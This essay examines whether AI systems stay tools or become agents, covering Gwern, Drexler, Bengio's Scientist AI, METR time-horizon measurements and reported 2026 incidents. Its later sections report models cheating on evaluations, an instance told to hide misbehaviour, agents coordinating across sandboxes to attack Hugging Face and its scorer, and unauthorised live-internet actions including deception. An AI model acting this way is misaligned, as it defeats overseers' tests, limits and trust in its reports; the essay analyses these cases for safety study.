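Suppose a chemist wants to know the temperature, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees, at which a glue fails. A program that chooses its own tests can start at 500, then try 250 or 750 depending on the result, and keep halving the range. Ten tests are enough to find the answer to within a degree, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. If the temperatures are picked at random, it takes about 2,000 tests to narrow the range that far on average. Gwern cites a theoretical result of this kind, in which the number of examples needed for an error of ε falls from roughly 1/ε to roughly log(1/ε).

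He finds the same advantage at every level of a neural network's work. A network does better if it can choose which part of an image to study and how long to compute. A network that has seen 99 photographs of dogs and one of a cat would learn more from another cat than from another dog, so it gains from choosing its own examples. AlphaGo first reached professional level by learning to predict moves in recorded human games. It became superhuman by playing against itself, which let it explore positions missing from those records.

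A tool that cannot choose what to try can be less safe as well as less able. A Go program trained only on human games may respond very badly to a strategy so poor that it never appears in those games. Gwern argues more generally that experts avoid the worst mistakes, so a system that studies only experts does not learn what those mistakes lead to.

But most of this choosing happens inside a computer. A program that chooses which corner of an X-ray to examine is still a tool if it then shows its conclusion to a doctor, and AlphaGo's practice games affected nobody. When the choices do affect the outside world, a person can often approve them first. The chemist could approve all ten tests in a few minutes and keep almost all of the advantage over running 2,000 random ones. The only loss is the delay, which is the drawback of human checks discussed earlier. The argument about intelligence adds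 something new when a system needs more real-world trials than anyone could approve and no simulation is good enough to replace them.

Gwern would object to treating the computer alone as the whole system. Drivers act on the routes that Google Maps displays, their journeys change the traffic, and the new traffic data return to Google. He assumes that Google also tests different versions on its users and keeps those that increase usage. He calls Google Maps a "secret agent" because, if that assumption is right, the process as a whole selects displays for their effects.

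Gwern's example of YouTube is better documented. The company replaced a system that predicted the next video with one trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a program for the results of its choices. According to him, a lead researcher on the project called this YouTube's largest single improvement from a launch in two years and said that "we can really lead the users toward a different state". Both systems only recommended videos, but YouTube had changed what it rewarded.

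### A short proof and what it assumes

Gwern also offers a proof, which he calls trivial, that agents can always match tools. An agent can do anything a tool can, since it can report its answer and do nothing else. The strategies open to a tool are therefore a subset of those open to an agent, so the agent's best strategy is at least as good as the tool's, and can be better where actions help.

This is true of the best possible strategies, but a real system has to find a good strategy first. Gwern says the agent needs enough data to learn when to stop acting, and a long enough future to make up for what it loses while experimenting. If an agent loses 5 points while it experiments and then scores 0.1 points more than the tool on every job, it catches up after 50 jobs. He also allows that someone could accept the proof and still think that agents and tools end up equally intelligent.

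The proof needs some further assumptions that he doesn't list:

- The score covers everything the owner cares about. If it leaves out a rare disaster, the agent with the higher score may be the worse one to buy.
- The ability to act costs nothing. In practice, a company may have to pay for extra security and insurance.
- Other people treat both systems alike. A hospital might give patient records to a program that can only read them and refuse them to one that can send emails.

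A driver who is free to break the speed limit can always do as well as one who must obey it, by choosing to obey it too, but nobody thinks this is an argument against speed limits.

### A tool that recommends an agent

People who only ask an AI tool for plans might still end up with an agent, because the best plan might require one. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, argues this in *Tools want to become agents*. Suppose someone asks a tool for the best way to reach a goal with the resources he has. These include his money, energy and influence, and also the tool itself, which may be the most capable thing he owns. For almost any goal, then, the best plan is to turn the tool into an agent that pursues that goal, and the smarter the tool, the better this plan is. The plan might not be this explicit. It might involve copying the software into a system that can act, or lead people to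 consult the tool so often, and follow it so faithfully, that it in effect makes the decisions.

For this to work, the tool only has to rank plans correctly. It doesn't have to want anything, despite the title, and the person who reads the ranking can still reject the plans.

One commenter objected that a tool told to do a finite task "and stop" would not create an agent, because the agent would not stop. The reply was that a program can suggest a plan and then stop, as instructed, even if the plan is to build an agent. Other commenters complained that the argument described no actual design. Armstrong accepted that he could be sure of the argument only in toy cases, and that finding out how far it applied to real systems would be a much longer project.

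In a different comment, someone asked how anyone would keep people from making a tool more like an agent when "each little bit seems like a good idea at the time". This concern seems closer to what happens in practice. A person who has approved 500 correct suggestions in a row may well tell the program to stop asking for approval, without any clever plan on the program's part.

### Many bounded services

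The engineer Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that very capable AI need not be an agent. He expected it to consist of many services, each doing a bounded task with bounded time and resources. Together they could do everything a general system can. Gwern summarises Drexler's claim as narrow tools winning economically despite the benefits of agency.

A government planning a railway, for example, might use one service to forecast passenger numbers, a second to propose routes, a third to estimate costs and a fourth to look for flaws in the proposals. Each would deliver its result and finish, and officials would then pick a route. None of the services would need a goal that lasted beyond its own task, and the government could test each one separately, which would be much harder if one system did everything.

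The obvious difficulty is the number of services required. In a passage from *Superintelligence* that Gwern quotes, Bostrom calls it infeasible to write special software for every task in a modern economy. Some tasks would have changed before the programmers finished, so software that learns new tasks would have a great advantage. Drexler answers that developing a new service is also a bounded task, which AI services can increasingly do.

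Some recent evidence supports him on this point. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, examined servers, small programs that give AI systems access to other software such as a calendar or a database. The share of new servers that showed signs of being written with an AI system's help rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% by February 2026.

But people mostly publish these servers for AI agents to use. In the railway example, officials decide which service to call and what to do with the result. When a general model makes those decisions, the combination is an agent even if every service is bounded. Drexler seems to have been right that narrow services would multiply, but it is much less clear that people will keep connecting them by hand.

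### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, wants to build a single, very intelligent system that isn't an agent. He and his colleagues proposed this "Scientist AI" in 2025, and he founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop it. According to LawZero's *Research*, agency requires intelligence, goals and *affordances*, meaning ways to affect the world. LawZero wants to increase the system's intelligence while limiting its goals and affordances. The system is modelled on an ideal scientist, who can predict what will happen without preferring one outcome to another.

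Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe the design in detail. It works roughly like this.

1. Software relabels the training text. If a forum post claims that a vaccine causes an illness, the data record only that somebody wrote this. Whether the vaccine does cause the illness is a separate statement, which may be true or false.
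2. Developers train a neural network, the Predictor, to estimate the probability of such statements from all the evidence. Users can then ask it what is true, which is a different question from what a person would say.
3. The training data stay fixed, and nothing in training rewards the Predictor for what happens after people read its answers. Bengio and colleagues call this *consequence invariance*. It rules out YouTube's method, and also the repeated testing on users that Gwern suspects at Google Maps.
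4. Separate code, which people can inspect, decides what to do with the predictions. Before it releases an answer, it asks the Predictor how much the release would raise the odds of specified harms. If the increase is too large, it withholds the answer.

Their main new result is an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

To define R, they group all possible Predictors by how well each fits the training data. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training starts, and C is the most by which training can multiply that share. In an invented example where R is one in a million and C is 1,000, the chance would be at most one in 1,000. They argue that R is tiny because a serious harm would require many consistent false reassurances, and random errors rarely form such a pattern. They expect C to be small because training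 contains no signal that points towards harm.

The proof is less controversial than whether its limit is reassuring. That depends on the values of C and R for an actual system, and Scientist AI is still a design. Bengio and colleagues specify what the relabelling software must achieve but do not provide a finished algorithm. The limit doesn't cover mistakes caused by a lack of data, people who use accurate predictions to do harm, or agents that people build around the Predictor. Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that the network might contain beliefs it can't express in language, which its stated reasoning would not reveal.

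Gwern would predict that such a system will be less capable, and the design gives up some of what he considers valuable. The Predictor can't try something in the world and learn from the result in the same training run, although developers can add the observation to the data for the next one. The design keeps the choices made inside the computation. A component called the Explainer selects intermediate statements to consider, such as the steps of a possible proof, and the Predictor judges how likely each one is. Nobody will know how much ability this design sacrifices until a working version can be compared with agents. LawZero (2026) announced in September that Canada and Germany would provide up to 300 million Canadian dollars towards building one.

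LawZero also expects Scientist AI to serve as a guardrail for other companies' agents. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an agent proposes installing a software patch and the Predictor forecasts what the patch would do. Using the Predictor for this check would remove most of the delay in the speed calculation. If its check took 0.01 minutes instead of a person's one minute, and the machine's part were 100 times faster, the job would take 0.1 minutes, a hundredth of the original time. The guarded system might be much safer, but it would still be an agent because no person would approve each action.

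### What people buy and build

Gwern accepts that regulation, fear of rare disasters, and the danger of many systems failing together may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but he thinks the pressure to adopt them will remain. Buyers also have ordinary reasons to hesitate.

One is reliability over many steps. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete ten steps without an error about 90% of the time, but 100 steps only 37% of the time. This may be why 68% of the people deploying agents in a survey that Stein cites restricted them, typically to at most ten steps before a person intervened.

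Liability is another reason to keep human approval. If an employee approves a payment, the company can show who made the decision and what that person knew. If an agent makes the payment, the company may face the responsibility gap that Krook discusses. A minute of an employee's time is easier to justify for a payment of a million dollars than for one of ten, so human approval will probably last longest where a single mistake is costly. This is consistent with Stein's study, which found that software that lets agents work in high-stakes occupations usually supports the less risky parts of the job, such as processing medical images but not authorising prescriptions.

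*Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to a book about the dangers of superintelligence, argues that AI companies are building agents rather than tools because users want agents and investors are excited about them. It quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who wrote in January 2025 that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year. It also argues that wanting a docile tool isn't enough to get one, because training a model to be more effective tends to make it behave more like an agent. If that is right, a company could build an agent without deciding to, which is the outcome Scientist AI is meant to avoid.

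Stein, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, has the most detailed figures on what agents can do. He uses "tool" for any function an agent can call, such as one that reads a file or sends an email. Most large developers support a common standard for these functions, the Model Context Protocol, and programmers publish servers that provide them in public online collections. Stein started with 73,338 possible servers from these collections. He removed duplicates and servers that no user had starred, then used a language model to filter out entries that weren't servers, such as documentation. This left 19,388 servers with 177,436 functions.

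The language model then sorted the functions into three groups. Perception functions read data, reasoning functions analyse the data, and action functions change something outside the agent. Fourteen people with advanced degrees checked 100 functions each and agreed with the model 81% of the time. To estimate use, Stein counted monthly downloads for the 3,854 servers that had download figures.

| Share of downloads | November 2024 | February 2026 |
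|---|---|---|
| Action functions, all publishers | 27% | 65% |
| Action functions, registered companies only | 21% | 71% |
| Functions for open settings such as the whole web | 41% | 50% |

Functions that only read data still made up about half of everything published, but functions that take actions had far more downloads. Much of the growth came from general-purpose functions that let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer. The number of servers that can make payments also rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

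A download shows that somebody installed a server, not that an agent used it. Stein had to assume that each installation meant one use of every function on the server, and he warns that the data may mostly reflect what developers are trying out. About 90% of the downloads were for software and other computing work, so they provide little information about hospitals or law firms.

A rise in action functions also doesn't prove that people are giving up control. Stein points out that an agent's autonomy depends on how someone configures it, not on which functions it has. A program that can send emails is still a tool if its user reads and approves each one. But once the program has that function, the user can turn it into an agent by changing a setting. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding program, the setting is called "dangerously-skip-permissions".

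## How current AI agents plan and adapt

When a car meets a wall, the driver has to look for another road. An AI agent that can act without asking for approval may try another approach itself when a command fails. Since 2025, researchers have measured how often this works and how long the jobs can be. They have also recorded cases of agents trying to get around obstacles that people had put there on purpose.

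### Measuring the length of a task

The best-known measurements come from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests what AI models can do without help. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced METR's time horizon. The procedure now works roughly as follows, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

1. METR collects self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a computer can score.
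2. Skilled people attempt most of the tasks, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. It estimates the times for the rest.
3. METR puts a model into an agent loop and runs it six times on each task.
4. It fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time people need, and finds the task length at which the chance is 50%.

The curve has this form:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

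Here t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and k controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. If h is 16 hours and k is 1, the agent has a 94% chance of completing a one-hour task, 80% for a four-hour task, 50% for a 16-hour task and 20% for a 64-hour task. It reaches 99% only on tasks that take a person less than ten minutes, so an agent with a long horizon can still fail often on short tasks.

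These chances reflect the mix of tasks as well as luck. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long an agent can keep working. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people.

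| Model | Date | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Released March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Released February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | Released April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | Released August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
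| Claude Opus 4.5 | Released November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Released February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Tested March 2026 | At least 16 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure |

The first five rows are estimates METR (2026) published in January, based on a new set of 228 tasks. METR corrected a statistical mistake in March, so its current figures for those models differ somewhat.

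From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, the horizon grew about 200 times in three years. Estimates of its current growth rate depend on the start date. In the January data, it doubled every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. In a year, the horizon would grow less than fourfold at the slower rate and about 17-fold at the faster one.

Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and use of software. If an agent is 99% reliable per step, noticing and repairing nine out of ten of its errors raises its chance of completing 100 steps from 37% to 90%. METR describes a typical long task as debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault and the agent has to remember what it has already tried.

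However, some of the agents' success comes from knowledge. METR also notes that agents can often write a program in one attempt where a person would need several. An agent that does this gets the same credit for the task as one that had to adapt along the way.

### What the tasks leave out

Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that we can learn almost nothing from METR's benchmark about whether AI models will replace workers or endanger anyone. Much of his case comes from limits that METR had already listed: a computer scores every task, no task involves other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalize mistakes. He also objects that the people METR timed were a very small and unrepresentative group.

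The lack of punishment matters most. An agent that can try ten repairs without penalty will look more adaptable than it would if the first bad repair deleted the customer's data. But Witkin goes too far in saying that the results show almost nothing. Opus 4.6 completes tasks that GPT-4 nearly always failed, and those tasks were just as artificial for GPT-4.

The human times are a weaker part of the method. METR compares agents with someone who has no background in the project, such as a new hire, and an experienced employee might need much less time for the same work. METR had also timed people on only five of the 31 tasks it rated at eight hours or more, and estimated the other 26, so the upper rows of the table are more reliable than the lower ones. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, adds that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which left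 METR with little evidence of where the model's ability ends. David Rein of METR called the measurement behind this estimate "extremely noisy."

The same proportional increase in the horizon can also represent different increases in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that every doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. For AI, two-minute tasks were nearly as hard as 30-minute tasks, but above 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily with length. Extending the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. If this analysis is right, much of the early growth in the table was easy to achieve, and the growth since Claude 3.7 Sonnet was harder to achieve than the same proportional growth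 at shorter horizons.

A time horizon measured on software tasks also doesn't apply to other kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a similar method to areas such as self-driving and operating a computer. It found similar exponential trends, but the horizons differed between areas. METR expects horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

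### Three scores for one model

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and got three incompatible results. The model often cheated by exploiting faults in the test environment or using strategies the task forbade. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same harness.

| How METR counts the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
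|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Too far beyond the tasks to be reliable |

The top of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work because leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It concluded from other test scores and the general trend that Sol was not far beyond the best models of the time. It also warned that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

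Counting cheating as failure makes sense if we want to know whether the model can do the job. For the comparison with the car, though, the cheating attempts are evidence of adaptation. When a task was hard to solve as intended, the model adapted towards the wrong outcome by finding another way to get the score.

METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, and published the results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that the capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, describes continued exponential growth in some capabilities and much weaker results on tasks that need judgement. For example, when METR asked models to design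 new tests for AI systems, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Part of the reason may be that reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, as it can in coding and mathematics.

### How often people step in

Agents still need human help in ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) covers tasks that the company's researchers gave to coding agents. Over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. These successes therefore do not show that the agents could have overcome every obstacle without help.

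In November, a second instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimated how often agents succeeded alone.

| Task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours of human work | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours of human work | 13% | 35% |

Success rates varied widely around the average, depending on the kind of work. Agents succeeded alone on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that OpenAI also warned that some of the improvement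 may come from changes in what researchers choose to delegate. This could bias the trend upward if researchers have learned which jobs agents are good at, or downward if they have started to trust agents with harder ones.

These rates look low next to METR's horizons. On the curve above, an agent with a 16-hour horizon would complete a six-hour task 73% of the time, about twice the rate OpenAI found for tasks of four to eight hours. The writer Ramez Naam concludes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks badly overstate what agents can do in practice. By his calculation, agents are 80% reliable only on tasks of up to about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. He had already raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks set by researchers.

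Part of the gap may come from differences in how fast people work. Naam mentions estimates that an expert in the field can be up to ten times faster than the people METR timed. If so, a six-hour task for an OpenAI researcher might be a 60-hour task by METR's standard, and the same curve would predict success only 21% of the time. OpenAI's agents did better than that. But a tenfold difference in speed can't explain the whole gap at 80% reliability, where Naam finds that benchmark-based estimates are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. Real work is evidently messier than the benchmark in ways that correcting for human speed doesn't capture.

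Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, looked for the point at which agents get stuck. They gave agents the central question of each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents did all the engineering, which must have included many small repairs, without human help, but they made no substantial progress on the questions. The papers' original authors graded the results and rejected both.

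Two papers are a small sample, and researchers may favour answers that resemble their own. Still, they had worked on the questions themselves and knew what an answer would require, whereas an automated check can only show whether a program runs. The failure also fits what METR found when it asked for new test designs. Agents adapt well when they get a signal that a step has failed, but a research idea that leads nowhere produces no error message.

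OpenAI's records show a similar division in planning. High-level planning made up a tiny fraction of the text its agents produced, and the company says people still set research priorities and decide which results to pursue. Infobae reports that the researchers who worked on the main training of GPT-6 Astra credited people with every central idea. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of them described working out ideas in conversation with an agent. One said his idea began to work well only after the agent suggested a change.

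The agents can still be useful. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up that company's research. Naam reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's internal measure of capability was rising 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, and its judgement that AI assistance probably accounted for most of the increase. Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. A large speed-up is compatible with frequent human intervention, since an agent that needs help once in an afternoon still leaves the researcher free for the rest of it.

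### Twelve hundred agents and a scorer

In July 2026, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation called ExploitGym. Each agent worked in its own *sandbox*, a computing environment closed off from other systems, and the agents were not supposed to have any contact with each other. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how they came to coordinate a several-day attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

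Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, one of the three investigators, writes in a short summary (Greenblatt, 2026) that within four hours the agents found a way to cheat that worked throughout the evaluation. They then spent days trying to get the scorer, the program that marked their work, to accept the cheats. About 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* puts the number of messages at more than 70,000 and the number of agents that took part in the attack at 700. The investigators concluded that the attack was apparently meant mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

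This requires planning over a much longer period than restarting a server does. The agents worked to learn about the scorer because that would help them reach their goal, and they shared what they found. However, an extract in the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* shows that one agent judged another's activity to be malicious and decided not to take part.

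The account has some weak points. The investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices, and 7% of the transcripts they examined were spoofed. Because the agents' records of their own work were not always reliable, a motive reconstructed from them is less certain than the attack itself. The measures meant to keep the agents apart had failed. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service that ran its training environments, and later restored it with more restrictions.

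Ajeya Cotra, another of the investigators, gives her personal view in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* and calls the attack a major warning shot. One reader suggests a simpler explanation, that the system was trying very hard to complete its task, and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator were useful for that. This explains the behaviour without assuming any further aim and fits the apparent motive, but it is not especially reassuring, because the task was an ordinary test that did not involve Hugging Face.

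### The British test runs

Later that month, on 28 July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a cybersecurity evaluation. It stopped the activity within about an hour and reviewed the records of 122 runs. It found that in ten of them, agents had taken 19 unauthorised actions in total against real people or organisations on the live internet.

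Seven models took part, but Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 actions, and a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two. The overall rate of about one run in 12 is therefore a poor guide to any particular model's behaviour. In the case that most concerned AISI, Mythos 5 kept up potentially deceptive behaviour towards a real person without specific instructions to do so.

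The agents did not break out of their sandboxes. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the filters the developers normally use to block harmful cyber activity. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* notes that the companies do not sell either model in the configuration AISI used, and that AISI asked people to interpret the incident "with caution and nuance". The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes AISI's technical paper as saying that the attempts were unsuccessful and that AISI knew of no real-world harm.

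Someone who regards AI as a tool can reply that people supplied every permission and connection, which is largely true in the British case. AISI set a hacking task, opened the internet to the agents and removed the filters, and without those decisions the 19 actions would not have happened. That is a good reason to hold people responsible. But AISI did not choose the actions, and learned of them only when it noticed the traffic. If a mechanic takes the brakes off a car, anyone who knows the hill can predict where it will roll, but nobody could have predicted which people the agents would approach just from knowing what AISI had switched on and off.

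The reply fits the Hugging Face incident less well. OpenAI supplied the computers, the task and, by mistake, whatever made the contact possible. But it had meant to keep the agents apart, and nobody had given them permission to use the message board. An agent that looks for gaps in its restrictions can find a connection its owners don't know they supplied, which is a reason not to rely on the list of permissions alone. The incident doesn't show that the agents had much power over anyone.

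### Long tasks and wanting

Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argued in a 2023 essay that skill at long tasks goes together with behaving as if one wants things. AI systems of the time were bad at long projects and showed little sign of wanting anything, and he thought these were more or less the same fact. Long projects run into unforeseen obstacles, and a system that finishes anyway has to keep steering back towards the result. By "wanting", Soares meant only this behaviour, whether or not the system feels anything.

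Evidence since then mostly supports him. Time horizons have grown greatly, and Kwa and colleagues name adapting to mistakes as one of the main causes. METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol, which can do tasks many hours long, using forbidden methods to reach a score more often than any other model. The British incident also fits, since both models that went beyond the task were among the strongest that summer.

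However, if a long task is by definition one with unforeseen obstacles, then anything that finishes it has steered around them, and the claim that skill at long tasks goes with wanting is nearly true by definition. No result could count against it, because whenever an agent gives up, as the agents of Kirgis and colleagues in effect did, one can say that it lacked both the skill and the wanting. To measure the two separately, researchers could take models with similar time horizons, change what their actions do partway through a task, as in the formal tests for agency, and see whether they all adapt. If some models finished long tasks mainly because they knew the answers, while others finished by recovering from surprises, that would show that skill can exist without wanting. METR's remark about programs written in one go suggests that this happens at least some of the time.

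Companies train models by rewarding them when a program passes its tests, and this could produce both longer horizons and a habit of pursuing the reward by any available route. If so, the two would rise together in today's models, but a different training method might produce longer horizons with much less of the habit. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to investigate, among other questions, whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour.

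Even if Soares is right, we can't infer from his claim which goals a system will act as if it has. OpenAI presumably wanted ExploitGym to measure its agents' skill at cybersecurity, but the agents steered with great persistence towards the scorer.

### Persistence and goals that outlast the task

An agent that wants something in this sense can stop wanting it when the task ends. A chess engine responds to every threat to its position during a game but does nothing to get a rematch. Similarly, an agent that has learned in training to keep trying might test six ways to restart a server, then stop when its user writes that the website has closed. An agent whose goal outlasts the task would still try to keep the server running, perhaps in secret or during a later job for someone else.

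One could look for the difference as follows.

1. Give an agent a task and let it get some way into it.
2. Cancel the task and make sure the agent has the message.
3. Give it an unrelated task, with the means to affect the old outcome still available.
4. See whether it spends effort on the old outcome, especially if this makes it worse at the new task.

Most of what the agents did in the July 2026 incidents, which were not experiments of this kind, looks like persistence within a task. The attack on Hugging Face served the evaluation that the agents were working on, even though it lasted for days and went far outside what OpenAI had intended. The British runs are slightly more ambiguous. According to Scientific American, some agents left behind accounts and materials that later agents could reuse. These may have been only by-products of the run. A lasting goal would have to keep guiding what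 an agent does after the reason for the goal has gone.

According to METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, the incidents OpenAI shared included attempts by the model to instruct another instance of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. A model might do this simply to get its current task accepted, if it has learned that detected cheating scores nothing, or it might be protecting something beyond the task. The attempt looks the same in both cases, so telling them apart would require knowing what the model does when no score is at stake.

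An agent that pursues a goal only until its task ends can still do a great deal of harm before then, and longer tasks give it more time to do so. But people can limit the harm simply by setting short tasks and stopping the agent between them. This would fail if the goal carried over from one task to the next, for instance through notes the agent had left for itself.

The cancelled-task test has its own weakness, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. METR observed that Sol often reasoned about the evaluation it was in. METR was somewhat reassured that Sol misbehaved so openly, since this suggests that OpenAI would also notice worse misbehaviour. But METR said it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. It believes ruling this out would require deep access to a company's internal systems,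 which pre-release testing does not provide.

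## How capability turns into danger

The harm an agent can do before somebody stops it depends on what it can reach and how long it keeps trying. A machine gun cannot try, plan, adapt or hide its mistakes, yet it is far more dangerous than most systems that can. The danger comes from the people who hold it and what it lets them do to people without comparable weapons.

### The gun and the army at Omdurman

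On 2 September 1898, a British-led army under Herbert Kitchener fought the army of the Mahdist State near Omdurman in Sudan. Kitchener had about 25,800 men, and their weapons included Maxim machine guns. The Mahdist leader, Abdallahi ibn Muhammad, had between 35,000 and 50,000 men. About 12,000 Mahdists died, 13,000 were wounded and 5,000 were taken prisoner. Kitchener's side had 47 or 48 dead and 382 wounded, so roughly 250 Mahdists died for each man he lost. The Mahdist figures are rounded, but even if only half as many died, the ratio would still be over 100 to one.

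The larger army lost, and there is no reason to think that the winners were cleverer. More than two-thirds of Kitchener's soldiers were Egyptians and Sudanese, so some came from the same country as the men they were shooting at, but their side had better weapons. The Maxim guns won the battle with help from artillery, gunboats on the Nile and a new railway that brought supplies across the desert. The guns needed that kind of support, since their ammunition had to be brought to the battlefield and a single Maxim firing at its full rate would use more than 30,000 rounds in an hour.

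Rapid fire was a capability of the guns, but the army had the power because it could bring them to Omdurman, supply them and aim them. If Abdallahi had captured the guns with their crews and ammunition, the same capability would have made him more powerful.

### Four routes to harm

Misuse by an army is only one way for a machine to hurt people. It helps to separate four.

- In an accident, nobody wants the harm and the machine does not select it. A car's brakes fail on a hill.
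- In misuse, a person wants the harm, or accepts it, and uses the machine to cause it.
- Dependence means that people arrange their lives or work around a machine until they cannot manage without it. They then suffer if it fails, or if its owner withdraws it.
- A system may also do harm through its own pursuit of an outcome. It selects a harmful step because the step leads towards some result, although no person chose that step.

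| Route | Machine gun | Ordinary car | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | A round goes off while the crew clears a jam | The brakes fail | It deletes the wrong files |
| Misuse | Soldiers fire on a peaceful crowd | A driver rams a crowd | A fraudster has it write to thousands of victims |
| Dependence | Troops who rely on the gun run out of ammunition | A town has no shops within walking distance | A firm has no staff left who can do the work |
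| Its own pursuit of an outcome | No | No | It gets round a restriction to finish its task |

AI agents can cause harm through accident, misuse and dependence, as cars and guns can. Such harm can be severe even when the machine has no goals; road crashes kill more than a million people a year. Only the last row of the table separates agents from cars and guns. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 belongs in that row because the agents chose steps that OpenAI had meant to prevent. Two routes can also combine. For example, a criminal might give an agent a harmful goal and let it find the means, which would make him responsible for the harm even though he didn't choose how it happened.

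The routes need different precautions. Suppose a computer network has 1,000 doors and one is unlocked. A faulty program that tries one door at random has one chance in 1,000 of getting through, which may be an acceptable risk. An agent that tries every door will get through. A precaution that makes accidents very rare can therefore be useless against a system that searches for a way in.

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) divide the ways AI could cause a catastrophe along similar lines. They add unsafe organisations and competition between developers, which are perhaps better seen as making the four routes more likely. They reject the rule that more capable AI means greater danger. For harm that starts with the system itself, they consider its capability, autonomy, access, persistence, strategic competence and the weakness of the safeguards. A system that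 has only some of these may do little damage, though a person can use a system with almost no autonomy to do severe damage. They also insist that evidence for one step towards a catastrophe is not evidence for the rest. For example, the July attack shows that agents can get round a restriction, but not that they could survive a determined effort to shut them down.

Sienicki and Sienicki argue that people can hand decisions to machines without becoming powerless, as long as they can still replace the machines or take the decisions back. The danger is that they gradually lose the ability to do either. A firm that dismisses its accountants because an agent does the accounts can hire new ones next month. If every firm does without accountants for 30 years, there may be none left to hire.

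### Power from tools

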